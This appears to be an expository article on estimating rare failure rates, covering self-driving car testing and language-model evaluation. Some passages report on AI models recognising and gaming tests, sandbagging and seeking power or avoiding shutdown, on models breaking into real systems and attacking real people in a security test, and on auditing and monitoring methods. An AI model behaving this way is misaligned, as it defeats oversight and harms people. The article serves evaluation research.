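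In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) extended the method to medical and science questions whose answer options change from one question to the next. They turned the model's second-favorite answer into a statement, asked whether it was true, and used the model's uncertainty about it to choose questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% across three sets of questions. However, only two of the nine active rules beat random sampling overall. Choosing by the model's uncertainty without adjusting for overconfidence nearly doubled the error. A tester who runs an active test once, with no known result to check it against, might easily pick one of the seven rules that did not beat random sampling.

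### Adding cheap predictions

Prediction-powered active testing, introduced by Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduces the dependence on a good surrogate. It uses a strong second model to guess the label of every item in the pool, which gives a guessed loss for each. The method then replaces each true loss in the weighted estimate with

loss − λ × (guessed loss − average guessed loss)

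The subtracted part averages zero over the whole pool, so it cannot bias the result if λ is fixed in advance, however bad the guesses are. SureSim combines real and simulated robot trials on a similar principle. If the correction and the original estimate have correlation ρ, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64% compared with ordinary active testing with the same draws.

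Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tables of numerical data and two image sets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It had lower error than random sampling on all six, except that one setting of λ only matched random sampling on one image set. Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on both image sets. The size of the gain depends on how well the second model's guesses track the true losses. Since these experiments did not include language models, Berrada's 32% remains the better guide for them.

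The new method also has confidence intervals that become accurate as the number of labels grows. Berrada and colleagues had estimated their error by resampling the weighted results of a single run, which worked well in most of their experiments but has no such guarantee. Checking only a method's typical error can also miss bias. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, repeated an active test of a text classifier and found that with 60 to 100 labels it tended to overestimate the accuracy. The typical error barely changed because the estimates also became less scattered.

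### Forecasting behavior that has not yet appeared

A pool of a few thousand questions can measure common mistakes, but it is of little use for a harmful answer that a model gives once in a million queries, because confirming a rate that low takes about 3 million trials without that answer. Testers of language models do have an advantage over testers of cars, since they can run exactly the same query many times or read the probability of each possible answer from the model.

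*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior. A model that refuses a query in one trial might give a harmful answer to it once in 10,000 trials. Recording only the refusal would discard that information, just as recording only "no crash" discards how close two cars came.

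The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected distribution and calculate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

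The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the upper tail approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution, which produces such a line. In practice, this means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following invented example, it halves:

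| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who ran each of the first thousand queries once would probably see nothing wrong. But a million queries are forecast to include one that gets the harmful answer more than a third of the time. The total risk can also be high when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get it.

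Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote the requests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close.

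Some forecasts were far off, however. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten worst.

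Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for key information. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were also right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The same study also looked at decisions an agent might make, such as whether to seek more power or avoid being shut down. It used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of instructions from imaginary developers. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in cases where no instructions in the sample had yet made the bad choice the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what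 it does when it has real tools.

The forecasting method that Jones and colleagues tested is passive because the tester draws the queries at random, though it gets more information out of each one. Like other passive methods, it relies on the test queries resembling those the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues tested a change in the number of queries but not in their type, and attackers will change the type of query they use when one approach fails. The forecasts also extended across at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would span six, using a line fitted to only ten points.

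### Provoking bad decisions, or looking for them in the record

Automated auditing is the language-model counterpart of falsification. An auditing model invents a situation in which the system might behave badly, plays the part of the user, and makes up the results of any tools the system tries to use. It can change its approach as the conversation develops. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the system's behavior. Automated auditing can test in an afternoon whether an agent would delete evidence of its own mistake, when the opportunity to do so might take months to arise in ordinary use.

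Its results have the same limits as those of other searches, and Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss behavior if it tries the wrong kinds of prompt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which four models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is encouraging, but like any search that finds nothing, it does not establish an upper limit on how often sabotage would occur in real use.

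The passive alternative is to search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. In four incidents, Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

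The four incidents came from 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and similar internal work, not from a sample of customers' conversations, and an incident of this kind was possible only where a model had internet access. The figures therefore don't give a failure rate for Claude in use. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed a set with internet access, which turned out to contain the fourth incident. Records of real events show that such events can happen, but a search of them can still miss some.

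### When the system recognizes the test

Cars rarely recognize when they are being tested, although Volkswagen's engineers did program diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may recognize a test without being programmed to, because the test is made of text and the model has learned from a great deal of text, including descriptions of AI tests. An email address that looks invented or a chance to misbehave that seems too convenient can be enough to reveal the test.

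Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien writes that a model might exploit it by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by appearing more cooperative than it is. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to both recognize tests and deceive could look harmless in evaluation and act differently once deployed.

Evaluation awareness is a growing problem in the most capable models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which makes this awareness harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it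 possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

One measure in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 comes close to showing how awareness of being tested affects behavior. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge decided whether this awareness had shaped a real choice. cheema reports that the judge found it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audits' other results are too favorable.

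Importance sampling cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because the weights adjust only for how often a scenario comes up and assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 situations that it believes are real, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90% of tests. The measured rate will then be one in 10,000, ten times too low, and running more tests will only make the tester more certain of the wrong number. Drawing the scenarios at random would not help if a simulator still produced them. The tester also cannot keep only the transcripts in which the model suspected nothing, because those may come from the duller scenarios.

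Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation is dangerous.

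### What realistic traffic can fix

One response is to make constructed tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool the institute built on Petri, an open-source auditing program, to simulate realistic deployments. But the models that Souly and colleagues studied could still tell evaluation from deployment.

Testers can also replay real traffic. They take a recorded conversation, stop it before the old model's reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. Because the request came from a real user, it has none of the clues that an invented one might contain that it is a test. A random sample of such requests also approximates the operational distribution, so testers can use it to estimate a failure rate. However, replay cannot supply situations that users have not yet brought about, and people may use a more capable model for different work. Rare failures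 also remain as rare in replayed traffic as in the original.

Replay has the same weakness as shadow mode in cars, because the recording contains only the results of what the old system did. This hardly matters when the system being tested gives a single answer. But a software agent may issue hundreds of commands, and as soon as it issues one that the old agent did not, there is no recorded result to return. The tester must then either simulate the result, which may reveal to the agent that it is being tested, or let the agent act on a real system, where its mistakes have real consequences.

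## When does active testing mislead?

Active testing can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion even when the system behaves the same in testing as in use. The most troublesome cause is a kind of failure that the chosen scenarios almost never produce.

### A missed kind of failure

The earlier example assumed that a system fails in 1% of hard scenarios, that 1 scenario in 10,000 is hard, and that ordinary scenarios never cause a failure. If the system also fails once in every million ordinary scenarios, perhaps when a low sun shines into its camera at one angle, its true failure rate is about two in a million.

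The tester doesn't know this and runs the same 19,000 tests as before, half of them on ordinary scenarios. Those 9,500 ordinary tests have about a 1% chance of producing a failure.

| | 99 campaigns in 100 | 1 campaign in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in hard scenarios | about 95 | about 95 |
| Failures in ordinary scenarios | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated rate, per million | 1 | 106 |
| 95% interval, per million | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 313 |

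In a typical campaign, the tester reports half the true rate, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value. In the rare campaign that includes an ordinary failure, that one failure has a weight of about 2, roughly 10,000 times the weight of a hard failure (0.0002). As with Feng and colleagues' on-policy training, the estimate is unbiased only because a rare, huge overestimate balances many underestimates.

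In the rare campaign that contains the odd failure, the tester will at least notice the enormous interval, but will then be tempted to dismiss the failure as a simulator glitch. Doing so would lead back to the wrong answer.

With this proposal, measuring the true rate to within 20% would take about 48 million tests, as many as passive testing. Overlooking one kind of failure removes the whole advantage of active testing, and the typical campaign's results would not reveal it.

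### Why the usual checks miss it

Testers calculate the confidence interval from the variation among their results. A failure that never occurred during testing adds nothing to that variation, so the interval accounts only for chance in how often the observed failures occurred.

Repeating the test doesn't help much either. The tester would need about 73 campaigns for an even chance of seeing one ordinary failure, and until one appeared, the results of the campaigns would all agree. The single-flow method that Helal and Elvira used for comparison had this problem.

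Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the variance a tester observes can be far below the true variance even in a very simple case. Each scenario is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails if the number is above an upper limit or below a lower one. The tester centers the proposal distribution on the upper limit. As failures get rarer, the true variance of the estimate grows exponentially relative to the square of the estimate, while the observed variance very probably stays modest.

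For example, suppose the system fails above 4 and below −3. Values above 4 occur 32 times in a million, and values below −3 occur 1,350 times. A proposal centered on 4 would draw a value below −3 only about once in 800 billion tests. The tester would therefore miss the far more common failure and report 32 failures per million instead of 1,382.

### Replacing the estimate with an upper bound

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE, is designed to give an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. It relies on orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that if the system fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario at least as extreme in all respects. For the cut-in, this means that a smaller gap or a higher closing speed never turns a crash into a pass.

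The method has five steps:

1. Collect scenarios from any search or sampling method, and record whether the system passed or failed each one.
2. Mark as safe every scenario that is no more extreme, in any respect, than one the system passed. If the car avoided a crash with a gap of 12 meters at 10 meters per second, it is also safe with any larger gap at any lower speed.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then shift its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the region marked in step 2. Treat all other scenarios as failures.
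4. Find the most probable scenario in this enlarged set of failures. Then find the most probable one in whatever part the first does not cover, and continue until the chosen points, called dominating points, cover the whole set.
5. Draw scenarios from a mixture of normal distributions, one centered on each dominating point, and use the weights to calculate the probability of the enlarged set.

If the assumption holds, the enlarged set contains every real failure, so the probability of that set is at least the failure rate. A poor neural network makes the bound looser but not wrong. The last step needs no more runs of the system, because the network has already labeled every scenario.

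If a tester skips the network and treats everything outside the region from step 2 as a failure, the region's jagged border produces far too many dominating points. In a simulated car-following test, this simpler method produced 5,644 of them, compared with 42 for Deep-PrAE.

Arief and colleagues first tried Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional problem with two separate kinds of failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one kind. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though their apparent error was less than 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE started with the samples from the same cross-entropy search, but its upper and lower bounds always contained the true failure rate. Cross-entropy with two normal distributions also worked well, but a tester would have to know that two were enough.

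In the car-following test, a human driver in front changed acceleration every four seconds for a minute. Random sampling produced no crashes, so there was no known crash rate to compare the estimates with. The simple cross-entropy method and splitting again gave lower estimates than a version of cross-entropy with 64 normal distributions, which suggests that both methods underestimated the rate.

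The theory in that paper covers normally distributed scenarios. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to most distributions whose extreme values become rare quickly. Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. Li and colleagues found that five of eight driving programs failed an easier version of a scenario they had passed, and the low-sun failure would break the assumption in the same way. If the system passed a hard scenario, Deep-PrAE would mark the milder ones as safe, including those where the sun causes a failure, so the "upper bound" could be too low.

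### Mixing in ordinary scenarios

In a defensive mixture, the tester draws a fraction α of the scenarios from a targeted proposal and the rest from the operational distribution. Yang and colleagues' method resembles this. The mixture requires no assumption about where failures lie. It avoids the bias that arises when certain failures are never drawn, and it keeps every importance weight at or below 1/(1 − α).

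The campaign of 19,000 tests was already very close to a defensive mixture with α = 0.5, and it still missed the ordinary failure 99% of the time.

The limit on the weights does make it possible to calculate an upper bound that accounts for unseen failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives this one:

bound = average + √(2V × ln(2/β)/n) + W × 7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

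The average and the variance V are computed from the weighted results, n is the number of tests, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. The last term allows for failures with the largest possible weight, even if none have occurred.

For the typical campaign, with W at 2 and β at 5%, the three terms are 1, 0.3 and about 906 per million. The bound is correct but more than 450 times the true rate. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million tests, whereas a passive tester needs only 3 million clean trials to show that a rate is below that level. In this example, active testing therefore saves tests only if ordinary scenarios are assumed to be safe.

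*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the certification company DNV, describes the full procedure as "find, target, certify". To find failures, the tester fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and runs new tests near the predicted border between passing and failing, with some random tests elsewhere. To target them, the tester draws a region around the predicted failures and samples from it as part of a defensive mixture. To certify the system, the tester runs the mixture and calculates the bound.

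In a test on a simulated drone, failures occurred in about 1.37% of flights. With a million flights, the procedure gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for passive testing. The search had missed some failures, but 85% of the flights came from the operational distribution, and at this failure rate they included many failures of every common kind. The improvement over passive testing was small, and the experiment doesn't show how the procedure would perform on failures as rare as one in a million.

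DNV also says that the guarantee holds only if the operational distribution is right and the simulator reflects the real system well enough. An error in either can make the bound wrong, however many tests the tester runs.

### The wrong frequencies

Importance sampling cannot correct a wrong operational distribution, and the resulting error can be much larger than the one the tester reports. If the share of hard scenarios could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 in 10,000, the rate of failures they cause is uncertain by a factor of six, even if the tester reports an error of 20%.

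A traffic model can match the real crash rate but get the causes of crashes wrong. In the 2025 preprint of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, the driver errors that the Michigan group tuned to match crash records all consist of temporarily overlooking something, such as a vehicle, traffic light or sign. But a driver who misjudges a gap while paying full attention moves differently from one who never looked, and the car being tested might handle one better than the other.

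People may also drive differently around an automated car. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) examined 319 rear-end crashes between human drivers and Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves within a limited area. The human-driven car hit the automated one in 252 (79%) of these crashes. Automated cars may brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it, or they may be good at not hitting the car in front. People were also driving some of the Level 4 vehicles manually at the time. If unexpected braking explains even part of the result, recordings of people following other people will give the wrong frequencies.

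The best way to handle uncertainty about the operational distribution is to calculate the failure rate under several plausible ones. This takes no new tests, because the tester can reweight the same failures, and the spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty matters. Recording more scenarios also helps. Measuring the frequency of a 1-in-10,000 scenario to within 20% takes about 960,000 recorded scenarios, which any car with suitable sensors can collect.

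A scenario generator can also report how unusual its scenarios are. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *How corner is a corner case?* (2026), the tester requests a risk percentile, and a request for the 90th should produce a situation riskier than 90% of what natural traffic might do next. Of 1,440 requests on highway data, 1,422 produced scenarios within 5 percentage points of the requested percentile. That precision is useful for building a test suite with a range of difficulty, but it's far too coarse for rare events. A scenario requested at the 99th percentile could be anywhere from the 94th up, and the scale hardly separates a 1-in-100 event from a 1-in-a-million one.

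### A simulator that differs from the world

One wrong number in a simulator can hide a class of failures. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the car in the cut-in example needs a gap of 11.25 meters if its brakes slow it by 8 meters per second every second, and 21.7 meters if they slow it by only 3. If the real figure is 3 but the simulator uses 8, the car would pass in simulation at every gap between 11.25 and 21.7 meters but crash at those gaps on the road, and importance sampling would reproduce the error.

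*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* includes an experiment with the same two braking figures. A simplified model with the stronger brakes gave a set of starting conditions from which a car with adaptive cruise control should never hit the car ahead. With the weaker brakes, the car crashed from 0.845% of those conditions. The find, target, certify procedure measured this crash rate accurately, but only because the second simulator had the weaker brakes.

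Differences in the surroundings are harder to spot. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset, with reports of real automated-vehicle collisions in California. They looked at the weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. Individual simulated collisions resembled real ones, but the frequencies of these features differed significantly. This is expected because DeepScenario's developers searched for collisions and did not try to reproduce their frequencies. Such a dataset can still be useful for falsification, where one realistic crash is enough, but its proportions are a poor guide to real risk. The five features also leave out much, including vehicle speed.

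Song and colleagues recommend validating simulators. The direct way is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. SureSim uses such pairs of runs to correct a robot's average score. When failures are rare, however, nearly all randomly chosen pairs would be passes in both settings, so they would show little about how well the simulator reproduces failures. Pairing hard scenarios and comparing how close the vehicles came to colliding makes more sense, because a simulator that gets these distances wrong will probably get crashes wrong too.

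### Scenarios nobody described

Scenarios missing from the tester's model have zero probability in the test, so no amount of sampling will produce them, and neither the weights nor the upper bound will account for them.

In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, and a driverless car from the company Cruise then dragged the pedestrian along the street, according to an expert comment from Science Media Centre Spain. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the car rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath, and that a human driver would probably have stopped. Even if a simulator generates many collisions, it cannot reproduce this failure if it ends each run at the first one.

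Lists of scenarios often come from human crashes, and they can leave out many of those crashes. The 14 skills in the Michigan group's competency test cover 71.5% of the crashes in local urban driving, though the group chose them as a demonstration and doesn't present them as complete. A longer list of human crashes would still leave out mistakes that only software makes.

The best way to widen the range of test scenarios is to let situations develop in continuous traffic instead of scripting each one. Testing this way showed that Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout. Testers can also continue each run after a collision and add incidents from other companies' vehicles. These measures cannot show that the range of scenarios is complete.

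### Crashes in unremarkable conditions

The Michigan group's 2025 preprint also raises a broader objection to testing extreme cases. It states that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, and the group therefore argues for testing basic competence as well as rare cases.

The statement cites Abdel-Aty and Ding, who compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. It seems to come from a table in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement, which gives the two conditions separately. The last row below is the smallest overlap that the other two rows allow:

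| Share of crashes | All automated vehicles (2,100) | Level 4 sample (548) | Human-driven (35,133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal road conditions | 93.5% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| No dangerous driver behavior | 94.4% | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Both, at least | 87.9% | 92.0% | 76.7% |

The statement therefore holds for the Level 4 sample, but the table doesn't show this for all 2,100 crashes. Nearly half of those crashes involved Level 2 driver assistance, which a person has to supervise.

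Both categories are also broader than they sound. "Normal road conditions" excludes roadworks, obstructions and earlier incidents, but not rain or darkness. "No dangerous driver behavior" appears to include every crash that was not recorded as caused by inattention, a ramp or defective equipment. A crash in which another driver ran a red light could fall into both categories.

Human drivers have an even higher share of their crashes in normal conditions, which suggests that the share mostly reflects where people drive. To turn a share of crashes into a risk, a tester needs to know how much driving took place in each condition. If normal roads had 99% of the driving and 93.5% of the crashes, the other 1% of driving would produce 6.5% of the crashes and be about seven times as dangerous per mile. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that public crash reports lack the mileage needed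 for such calculations. Abdel-Aty and Ding also consider it unworkable to compare automated and human-driven vehicles directly, because the amounts of driving are so different.

They instead matched each of the 548 Level 4 crashes with five human crashes at a similar place and time. The odds that a crash was a Level 4 crash rather than a human one were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high when the vehicle was turning. These ratios compare crashes with other crashes, so they don't mean an automated car is five times as likely as a human driver to crash at dusk. The dawn and dusk result is also based on only about 14 Level 4 crashes.

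The figures are a reasonable argument against spending most of a test on roadworks and strange obstacles. They are much weaker evidence about hard interactions with other road users, because the table doesn't include gaps or closing speeds, and a four-meter cut-in can happen on a dry, empty-looking road at noon. Autoware's collisions in supposedly easy roundabout cases are better evidence for testing basic competence, since the testers knew exactly how difficult those cases were.

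### What passive testing does better

A passive tester who ran 19,000 ordinary scenarios on the system from the start of this section would probably see no failures. The tester could then say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300. That claim is much weaker than the active tester's claim of one in a million, but it's true, and it doesn't depend on knowing which scenarios are dangerous. If the tests are run on real roads, it doesn't depend on a traffic model or a simulator either.

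Failures found by passive testing also give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. If the trials are independent, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures (the Good–Turing estimate). If 20 failures include five kinds that have each occurred once, the chance is about one in four. This method doesn't work for failures from an active search, because the search determines which kinds come up repeatedly.

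Testers can also use the two methods in sequence, finding a failure passively and then measuring it actively. About 3 million ordinary scenarios would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing the low-sun failure at least once. That is about 160 times as many tests as the active campaign, but only a sixteenth of the 48 million needed to measure the true rate passively. Once the tester had traced the failure to the sun, they could measure it actively too, using a new proposal that makes a low sun more common. If the simulator doesn't model glare, though, the failure will appear only on real roads.

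## How is the evidence combined in the decision to deploy?

Passive testing can't measure a death rate before a car goes into service, and active testing can miss a whole kind of failure. Developers of self-driving cars therefore collect both kinds of evidence in stages that gradually expose the public to more risk.

| Stage | Where the scenarios come from | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Hard cases that testers select, plus replayed or random traffic | Active and passive |
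| Closed track | Conflicts that testers stage | Active |
| Supervised driving | Ordinary traffic, with a person ready to take over | Passive |
| Limited driverless service | Ordinary traffic on approved streets, in approved weather | Passive |
| Expansion | Ordinary traffic in more places | Passive |

On public roads, the company chooses where the car drives but not what other people do there.

Starting with a small service makes sense because the expected harm depends on the number of miles driven as well as the failure rate. American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A car ten times as deadly would still have only about a 10% chance of killing someone in its first million miles. Tests before a small launch therefore need to rule out a very dangerous car, but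 don't yet need to show that the car is slightly safer than a human driver.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The company has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides whether a release is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, from cybersecurity to obeying traffic rules. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the same review applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

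The clearest example of active testing among the twelve is collision avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how testers choose situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. They find these situations in human crash and near-crash data, Waymo's own test driving and the knowledge of its engineers. They stage many of these situations on a track and turn the sensor recordings into simulations, so that they can test a new version of the software within several weeks.

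Waymo compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. No real driver meets this standard all the time, because everyone looks away from the road occasionally. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best result counts, whereas a person would have to pick one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. The car has to do at least about as well as the model in each group of related scenarios, because a good overall average could hide poor results with cyclists, for example.

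These scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the tests can't give a crash rate, which Kusano and colleagues say is not their purpose. Waymo predicts the crash rate separately by combining collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with simulations of how those events could have turned out. It then compares the result with human drivers at each level of severity. This evidence is mostly passive in origin, since the events arose during driving and were not chosen by a tester.

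Another criterion covers situations that could cause severe injuries. Waymo checks how the car performs in the ones it can foresee and considers how quickly new ones turn up. As in the Good–Turing estimate, the rate of new discoveries gives some idea of how much the list is still missing.

A specialist reports on each of the twelve methods, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No formula combines the results, and Favarò and colleagues consider a complete numerical total of the risks unachievable at present. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes a target harder to relax after a disappointing result. The board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as a slower rollout, a limit on the fleet's total mileage or a smaller share of the miles in an unfamiliar city. Single events have blocked entire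 deployments, although no single criterion automatically decides the outcome.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described a similar policy of delaying a launch until the company had dealt with critical issues. The published account's main weakness is that it omits the numerical targets, so an outsider can judge whether the procedure is sensible but not whether Waymo's standards are strict. The people who set the targets and approve the releases all work for the company.

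### What the driverless miles show

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) appeared in August, but the fleet had already gone well past the distance in its title. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
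|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Random variation in a count of three is large, but the reduction is probably still at least 85%. The true count could be slightly higher, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and can't always obtain them.

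Deaths are much harder to assess. At the current human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about 2.8 deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so if that count is complete, no more than three crashes were fatal. The table shows what the mileage would establish in each case, assuming one death per fatal crash:

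| Deaths so far | Upper limit on death rate, per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Total miles to show a rate below 1.02, with no further deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million |

Even with no deaths, the miles driven through June would fall just short of the 294 million needed to show that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed that total since then. With one or more deaths, it would need to drive much farther.

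The distance needed also depends on how safe the cars are. If their death rate is a fifth of the human rate, in line with the reduction in injury crashes, 617 million miles would give Waymo an 87% chance of showing that its death rate is below the human rate. If their death rate is half the human rate, Waymo would need around 2 billion miles for a similar chance. Both results come from exact probabilities, because the RAND formula gives too low a figure with so few deaths. If the death rate is a fifth of the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 47 billion miles.

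The national death rate is only a rough benchmark for a city taxi service. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The comparison is also somewhat biased against Waymo, because its figures count a crash with a human driver against the Waymo car's miles alone, while the national figures count a crash between two human drivers against the miles of both cars.

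Active testing also provides evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

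### Koopman's objections

In December 2025, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University gave a mailing list for safety engineers several reasons to doubt that calculations like RAND's can show a car to be acceptably safe. One was that every software update may invalidate the earlier experience. Waymo's record combines miles from many software versions. Waymo says that separating the miles by version would leave too few for each, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that its release review deals with new software.

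The releases Waymo approved were much safer than human drivers on average, which is evidence that its review works. But the average is weak evidence about any particular release. Suppose a faulty update had ten times the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 4 million miles. It would have about 27 such crashes instead of 3, making it more dangerous than human drivers, yet the overall reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82% to 80%. A gradual rollout with close monitoring should catch such an update.

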